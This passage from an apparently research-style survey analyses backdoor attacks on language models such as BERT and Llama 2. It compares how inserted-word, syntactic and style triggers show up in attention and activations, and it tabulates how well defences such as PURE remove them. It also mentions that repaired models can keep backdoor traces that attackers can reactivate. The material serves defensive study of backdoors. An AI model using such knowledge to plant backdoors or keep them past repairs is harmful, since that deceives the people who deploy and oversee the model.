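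The equivalent test for PURE would remove random heads and then fine-tune the model. It would need many more than five runs, because the pruning-only results varied so much over five. It should also include clean models, as Zhao and colleagues' test did, to separate errors caused by the remaining backdoor from errors caused by the repair.

Even a repair that reaches the error rate of a clean model may leave traces of the backdoor. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) argues that a backdoor's features can remain even when the attack success rate is very low, and describes ways an attacker can use them to reactivate the backdoor. One of these attacks only requires querying the repaired model. A defender could test for such traces by briefly retraining the repaired model and a clean one on a few triggered texts. If the repaired model learned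 the backdoor much faster, some of it was probably still there.

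## Why inserted words leave clearer traces than syntax or style

Nearly all the evidence that attention concentrates on a trigger comes from inserted words and short phrases. A syntactic pattern or a writing style might leave a fainter trace simply because of how softmax turns a head's scores into attention weights.

### One large score or ten small ones

Suppose a text has 20 tokens with equal scores, so each receives 0.05 of the attention. If poisoned training adds 5 to the score of one token, its weight becomes

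e⁵ / (e⁵ + 19) ≈ 0.89

If training instead adds 0.5 to the scores of ten tokens, the total increase is the same, but the weight of each of the ten is only

e^0.5 / (10e^0.5 + 10) ≈ 0.06

(These numbers are an illustration and don't come from a real model.)

Zhao and colleagues used attention variance to find suspicious heads. It is about 0.039 for the single large score and 0.00016 for the ten small ones. The maximum for 20 tokens is 0.05, so the large score gives nearly the strongest possible signal and the small ones give almost none.

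The focus-head criterion also separates the two cases. If every token in the text has these scores, all 20 tokens give their largest weight to the token with the added 5, and the head meets the criterion at any threshold. With ten small increases, ten tokens tie for the largest weight. If slight random differences break the ties, each of the ten receives the largest weight from about two of the 20 tokens. This share of 0.1 is well below 0.3, the lowest threshold used in the studies of focus heads.

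A head can still respond strongly to a trigger that covers ten tokens. If training adds 5 to the score of each token, the ten together receive 0.99 of the attention, but none receives more than 0.10. The variance is then about 0.0026, one fifteenth of the variance for a single-word trigger. If the value vectors of all ten tokens push towards the attacker's label, the head may influence the prediction just as much as a head that concentrates on "cf".

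### Four possible explanations

The arithmetic shows that a backdoor can use attention without concentrating it, but not why training would produce concentrated or diffuse attention. At least four explanations are plausible, and several could be true. The evidence for each is indirect because the experiments compare whole attacks that differ in several ways.

Apart from its position, a fixed trigger word such as "cf" enters the model as the same vector every time, so an attention head that learns to match this vector can find it in any text. Two sentences with the same syntactic pattern may share no words, and the model has to compute their structure before any vector can represent it. The attack that changes only the trigger word's embedding shows that one altered vector is enough for an insertion backdoor, and a syntactic pattern has no embedding to alter. But that attack doesn't show that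 attention concentrates because the trigger's vector is always the same. Researchers could test this by letting any of 10, 100 or 1,000 rare words act as the trigger and measuring whether attention becomes less concentrated as the number grows.

A model can also change how it treats a rare token such as "cf" without making mistakes on ordinary texts, while changing how it treats subordinate clauses would affect many ordinary sentences. Rarity can't be essential, though, since the 2022 study of drifting heads found strong attention concentration on triggers from a list of neutral words. Rarity may still make concentration stronger, which an experiment with trigger words of different frequencies could test.

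Another possible reason is that one word is enough to predict the label. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin and colleagues suggest that the model relies on the trigger as the "simplest and most direct" cue and largely ignores the rest of the text. If so, inserted triggers should be easier to learn from a few examples. Lyu and colleagues altered only 1 percent of the training texts and trained BERT sentiment models with and without an added training term that increases attention to the trigger. The table shows attack success rates averaged over three models. In the last two columns, the attacker altered only texts that already had the target label, which makes the backdoor harder to learn.

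| Trigger | Labels changed | With added attention | Labels unchanged | With added attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 99.9% | 100% | 21.8% | 100% |
| Fixed sentence | 99.8% | 100% | 57.6% | 100% |
| Two names in a generated sentence | 92.8% | 100% | 60.6% | 99.6% |
| Bible style | 60.9% | 74.2% | 38.4% | 49.1% |
| Syntactic pattern | 60.8% | 67.8% | 36.1% | 43.9% |

When the attacker changes the labels, the model learns inserted triggers almost perfectly from 1 percent of the data, but style and syntax triggers work on only about 61 percent of texts, some of which the model would have misclassified anyway. This fits the idea that a single word is an easy clue, although a repeatable embedding would have the same effect. The pattern does not always hold, since the style trigger reached 92.6 percent in RoBERTa. When the labels stayed the same, the fixed sentence also did better than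 the rare word despite consisting mostly of common words, which is further evidence that rarity is not essential.

The added attention term is a partial test of whether concentration helps. It raises the attack success rate to nearly 100 percent for every inserted trigger but adds only 7 to 13 points for style and syntax. GPT-2, a decoder-only model, showed a similar difference on the sentiment task. Concentrated attention may do little for a distributed trigger. However, the term rewards attention to the trigger's tokens, and for a trigger sentence it sums their weights. If every token of a rewritten text counted as part of the trigger, the sum would always be 1 and the term would have no effect. If only some tokens counted, the result would depend on which ones. The small gains may therefore reflect the difficulty of deciding which tokens belong to a distributed trigger.

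Syntax and style triggers may use features that the pre-trained model already has. BERT learns a good deal about grammar and style by predicting missing words, and Yi and colleagues cite research finding that individual activations carry information about syntactic structure as well as particular words. An attacker might only need to connect such a feature to a label, which could require little change in attention.

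*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* provides some evidence that backdoors reuse existing features. Besides the shared heads, it found cosine similarities of 0.13 to 0.80 between the model's representations of a trigger and of the language that the trigger produces. Similarities between different languages were closer to zero. But the triggers were inserted Latin phrases, so reuse is not unique to distributed triggers. Because the shared features concerned the language of the output, the study also doesn't show that a classifier recognises a syntactic trigger with features it had before the attack. One could test this by finding the direction that represents the syntactic pattern in a clean BERT, removing it from a backdoored model, and measuring whether the attack still works.

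### Phrases and inserted sentences

An inserted phrase or sentence leaves a clearer trace than a syntactic pattern but a less clear one than a single word. It has a definite location and uses the same words every time, but the attention on it can be spread across several tokens.

The tokens in a trigger don't always receive equal attention. For triggers that the tokeniser splits into pieces, Shen and colleagues call the token that receives most of the [CLS] token's attention the "star" and the nearby tokens that strengthen it "planets". In the "uw" example, the star is "u" and the planet is "##w". [CLS] gives "##w" little attention in most layers, so the backdoor appears to depend on "u" alone, although it needs both tokens. A longer phrase could behave in the same way if early layers gather its information into a single token. Later heads would then concentrate on that token just as they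 do on a single-word trigger.

The focus-head criterion can miss a trigger phrase if no single word in it consistently receives the most attention. Suppose a head gives each word of a three-word trigger about 0.3 of the attention in all 20 rows, with slight differences so that each word ranks first in six or seven rows. The trigger receives about 0.9 of the attention, but no word ranks first in more than 35 percent of the rows. The head therefore fails at the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6 that the drift study used for longer texts.

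Lyu and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2023 measurements by combining the tokens of a trigger into one, but the combined weight needs a different baseline. If attention were spread evenly, a trigger of k tokens in a text of n tokens would receive k/n of it. A seven-token sentence in a 35-token text would therefore receive 0.20, while a single token would receive 0.03. Researchers who compare word triggers with sentence triggers should subtract this baseline or divide by it. For a syntactic pattern that includes the whole text, k equals n, and the combined weight is always 1.

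### Measuring attention to a paraphrase

The standard tests for attention concentration require a trigger position, and the test for drifting heads also requires a clean text that differs only by the insertion. A paraphrase provides neither, so in the earlier example about watching a child suffer, a head whose focus moves from "pleasure" to "suffer" may just be responding to the new wording. A weak result for a syntactic trigger could therefore mean that the trace is weak or that the test can't measure it.

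This problem extends beyond paraphrases. Lyu and colleagues ran their detector, AttenTD, on models trained with the added attention term, using 12 models for each attack, half of them backdoored. For the rare-word trigger, training had deliberately strengthened the trace that AttenTD looks for, yet its accuracy was 50 percent, no better than guessing, which they attribute to its fixed list of candidates. For style and syntax, the accuracy was 67 percent, but that is only two more correct answers out of 12 and probably means very little. AttenTD's accuracy is therefore almost useless for ranking triggers by how much attention they attract.

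Some measures, such as attention variance, do not require a trigger position, so one could compute them for a syntactic trigger exactly as Zhao and colleagues did for "bb". The maximum variance for a text of n tokens is 1/n, so a paraphrase that changes the text's length also changes the scale. Multiplying the variance by n corrects for this.

The new wording needs a control as well. Researchers could rewrite the same texts with a harmless syntactic pattern and run both versions through a clean and a backdoored model:

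effect of the backdoor = (trigger pattern − harmless pattern, in the backdoored model) − (the same difference in the clean model)

Suppose the largest attention weight in a head averages 0.40 for the trigger pattern and 0.25 for the harmless one in the backdoored model, and 0.30 and 0.24 in the clean model. The differences are 0.15 and 0.06, so the backdoor's effect is 0.15 − 0.06, or 0.09. Without the clean model, one would estimate the effect as 0.15, which is two thirds too high.

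Distributed triggers may also be partly localized in particular tokens. Most texts with the usual syntactic trigger contain an opening word such as "when" or "if" and a comma between the two clauses, and Bible-style rewrites often contain words like "lord". A model could learn to rely on these tokens, and attention might then concentrate on the comma much as it does on the inserted word "cf". Since many ordinary texts contain commas, a test of this would have to include clean sentences with a comma in a similar place.

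### PURE's results for different triggers

Researchers lack a direct measurement, so they have used the success of attention-based repairs as indirect evidence. Jin and colleagues applied PURE, which prunes attention heads and penalises concentrated attention, to BERT and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Before repair, the attacks succeeded on 90 to 100 percent of triggered texts in BERT and 76 to 89 percent in Llama 2. The table shows the rates after PURE.

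| Trigger | BERT, sentiment | BERT, news topics | Llama 2, sentiment | Llama 2, news topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted rare word | 16.98% | 18.21% | 33.45% | 37.04% |
| Exclamatory sentence | 28.23% | 27.23% | 39.49% | 44.78% |
| Word substitutions | 20.15% | 18.73% | 28.44% | 35.01% |
| Rewriting by ChatGPT | 29.46% | 28.14% | 35.45% | 46.85% |
| Syntactic pattern | 35.26% | 33.65% | 40.24% | 43.61% |

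After PURE is applied to BERT, attacks that use the syntactic pattern still succeed about twice as often as attacks that use inserted words, and the success rate for the exclamatory sentence falls in between. On Llama 2, the gap is much smaller, mainly because PURE works less well against inserted words. Zhao and colleagues designed PURE for encoder models such as BERT, and Llama 2 has no [CLS] token, so the smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that the two triggers leave more similar traces in Llama 2.

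Jin and colleagues claim the difference arises because attention is more dispersed for "sentence-level" triggers such as syntax and style, but they do not report the attention weights that would show this. The results for word substitutions are also hard to reconcile with a simple version of the claim. A substitution trigger has no single location, yet PURE works almost as well against it as against inserted words on BERT, and slightly better on Llama 2. Perhaps one or two of the substitutes are unusual enough to act like inserted words.

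On BERT sentiment models, repairs that don't select anything by attention also leave more attack success for the syntactic pattern than for inserted words. The gap is 10 points for Fine-Pruning and 23 for maximum-entropy fine-tuning, compared with 18 for PURE, which does select by attention. Much of PURE's gap in this setting could therefore come from something that affects all three repairs. In the other three settings, PURE has the largest gap, at 15 points for BERT on news topics and about 7 points for Llama 2 on each task, while the gaps for the other two repairs range from 8 points to slightly below zero. This is some evidence, though not strong, that attention-based repairs are particularly weak against syntactic triggers.

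### Clean models and the same paraphrases

One likely cause of the shared gap is that rewriting can make even a clean model give the target label. Zhao and colleagues measured this directly on negative SST-2 sentences, with positive as the target label. The last column of the table is the backdoored model's rate after a repair minus the clean model's rate after the same repair.

| Trigger | Repair | Backdoored BERT | Clean BERT | Difference |
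|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word (BadNets) | Ordinary fine-tuning | 100% | 8.27% | 91.73 |
| Rare word (BadNets) | PURE | 14.63% | 10.28% | 4.35 |
| Syntactic pattern | Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.73% | 25.47% | 16.26 |
| Syntactic pattern | PURE | 34.53% | 30.28% | 4.25 |
| Bible style | Ordinary fine-tuning | 35.37% | 17.80% | 17.57 |
| Bible style | PURE | 29.53% | 23.22% | 6.31 |

After PURE, the attack success rate is more than twice as high for the syntactic pattern as for the rare word, but both rates are just over four points above the clean model's. For style, the gap is about six points. So in this experiment, most of the syntactic attack's remaining success comes from mistakes that a clean model would make too.

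Ordinary fine-tuning had already removed most of the syntax and style backdoors, and PURE reduced the difference by about 95 percent for the rare word, 74 percent for syntax and 64 percent for style. PURE also did no better than ordinary fine-tuning at a higher learning rate, which left attack success at 33.35 percent for syntax and 28.22 percent for style.

Fine-tuning was much less effective in *Hidden Killer*, where the syntactic trigger still worked on 91.53 percent of texts after further training on clean data. The amount of clean data may matter, since Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on 60,570 texts, whereas Jin and colleagues had 6,920 SST-2 training sentences. Jin and colleagues found 67.34 percent attack success after fine-tuning with a different learning rate for each group of heads. A large clean dataset contains many correctly labeled sentences that begin with a subordinate clause,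 so it can weaken a syntactic association in a way that it can't weaken the association with "cf".

The clean-model rates from Zhao and colleagues may not apply to the results of Jin and colleagues. If they did, with 10.28 percent for words and 30.28 percent for syntax, the backdoor effect left after PURE on BERT sentiment models would be 6.7 points for words and 5.0 for syntax, and the gap would disappear. But the alignment method of Jin and colleagues lowered the syntactic attack's success rate to 15.66 percent, far below 30.28 percent. Their target label was negative rather than positive, so their clean model may make fewer mistakes in that direction, or alignment may have made the classifier less likely to predict "negative". If the clean rate for syntax were about 15 percent, PURE would have left a real backdoor effect of about 20 points. Settling this would require testing a clean model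 on the same paraphrases.

Results on AG News, a news-topic dataset, give a rough cross-check because a misclassified text can receive any of three wrong labels. Yi and colleagues found that clean models misclassified 22.67 percent of syntactic rewrites, so at most that share could receive the target label by mistake. When Jin and colleagues applied PURE on the same dataset, 33.65 percent of rewrites still received the target label. If the two sets of paraphrases are similar and PURE did not greatly increase ordinary mistakes, the backdoor accounts for at least about 11 percentage points.

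### The attention penalty and distributed triggers

The separate tests of PURE's two parts are more informative about attention than its overall results. Zhao and colleagues ran these tests on distributed triggers too. The table gives attack success on SST-2.

| Trigger | Ordinary fine-tuning | Penalty only | Pruning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word (BadNets) | 100% | 14.25% | 46.45% |
| Syntactic pattern | 41.73% | 40.05% | 35.56% |
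| Bible style | 35.37% | 34.02% | 27.43% |

Relative to the clean model's rate after ordinary fine-tuning, the penalty removes about 93 percent of the rare-word backdoor but only 10 percent of the syntactic one and 8 percent of the style one. The last two reductions are each less than two points, within the variation between runs. Pruning works better than the penalty on these two distributed triggers, removing 38 and 45 percent. It may work by damaging the model generally, since another comparison found that pruning random heads was about as effective against a syntactic trigger as pruning low-variance heads.

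This is probably the best evidence that an insertion backdoor depends on concentrated attention and a distributed one does not. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because Zhao and colleagues set the penalty's strength to 0.15 for rare words and 0.05 for the other triggers. A stronger penalty might not have helped, though, since much higher strengths tended to raise attack success. A more serious limitation is that ordinary fine-tuning had already removed most of the distributed backdoors. What remained may have been unusually resistant and might not work the same way as what disappeared.

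### Similarity between heads

A different measure of attention does show a clear change under a syntactic trigger. It is the cosine similarity between heads that Jin and colleagues use in their alignment method, calculated here for the attention from generated tokens to prompt tokens in Llama 2. If p and q list these attention weights for two heads, the similarity is

(p₁q₁ + … + pₘqₘ) / (√(p₁² + … + pₘ²) · √(q₁² + … + qₘ²))

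The similarity is 1 if the two heads distribute their attention in the same proportions and 0 if they attend to entirely different tokens. Jin and colleagues report the 99th percentile, the value that only 1 percent of similarities exceed.

| Trigger | Clean texts | Triggered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 0.9149 | 0.9921 |
| Syntactic pattern | 0.8854 | 0.9717 |
| Several inserted phrases | 0.9298 | 0.9954 |

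The third attack activates the backdoor only when "cf", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024" all appear. The similarity rises in all three cases, and the syntactic trigger has the largest absolute rise, at 0.086 compared with 0.077 for the inserted word. The inserted word has the larger effect when the change is measured relative to the distance from perfect similarity, which shrinks to about one eleventh of its original value for the inserted word and about a quarter for the syntactic trigger. On either scale, the syntactic trigger evidently changes attention.

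Cosine similarity can detect agreement between heads that single-token measures miss. In the softmax example, a head that adds 0.5 to the scores of ten tokens has very low variance and probably fails the focus-head criterion. If a second head adds 0.5 to the same ten tokens, the similarity between the two heads is 1. Several heads could similarly respond to the conjunction, comma and main verb of a syntactic trigger without any of them concentrating on one token.

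But similarity can also be high without a shared focus. If the second head instead adds 0.5 to the scores of the other ten tokens, the two heads favour completely different words, yet their similarity is still 0.89, because attention weights are always positive and both heads spread them widely. Jin and colleagues expect a value closer to zero for heads with unrelated patterns, which is true only if the heads concentrate their attention. Two heads that each add 5 to the score of a different token have a similarity of about 0.01. Subtracting the average weight of 1/n before calculating the similarity would largely solve this problem. The two heads that favour different halves of the text would then have a similarity of −1.

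Heads could also have similar attention patterns because of the model's answer rather than the trigger. The prompt for news classification lists the four possible labels, and the attack makes the model answer "World". Many heads might attend to "World" in that list whenever the model is about to give that answer, whether an inserted word or a syntactic pattern led to it. This would explain why very different triggers have similar effects. Researchers could test this by measuring the similarity for clean news stories that really belong to "World". They should also run the triggered texts through a clean Llama 2, since rewriting alone might make the heads more alike.

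The attacker's intended output affects how well a repair works even when the trigger stays the same. Jin and colleagues used three inserted triggers to make language models either refuse requests or change the sentiment of their answers. After their alignment repair, the average attack success rate in Llama 2 was 13.7 percent for refusals and 21.6 percent for changed sentiment, compared with 11.7 and 21.4 percent in Mistral. They suggest that sentiment affects word choices throughout an answer and causes less concentrated attention abnormalities. If that is right, a diffuse output can make a backdoor's trace faint, as a diffuse trigger can.

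### Activations under comparable conditions

Inserted and distributed triggers differ less consistently in activations than in attention. The BadActs experiments allow a fairly well-matched comparison because Yi and colleagues trained the same version of BERT with the same settings for all four types of trigger. The average AUCs given earlier are higher for inserted triggers, but the AUCs for individual datasets vary considerably.

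| Trigger | SST-2 | Yelp | Offensive language | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 98.77 | 99.82 | 98.91 | 92.41 |
| Fixed sentence | 97.96 | 99.81 | 95.46 | 98.16 |
| Bible style | 87.37 | 99.28 | 98.33 | 99.42 |
| Syntactic pattern | 88.83 | 95.59 | 85.37 | 97.24 |

On SST-2, both inserted triggers are easier to recognise than style or syntax. On AG News, rare words are the hardest to recognise and the Bible style is the easiest. The AG News result may partly reflect the wording rather than the backdoor, since biblical language changes a news report far more than an inserted "cf" does.

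These results show that distributed triggers can leave strong traces in activations, but Yi and colleagues did not measure attention in the same models. Jin and colleagues measured attention under both types of trigger, but in Llama 2 and without a comparable count of abnormal activations. Measuring both in the same BERT models, with a clean model run on the same texts for comparison, could show whether a syntactic trigger has a weak effect across the whole network or mainly an effect that single-token attention measures do not detect.
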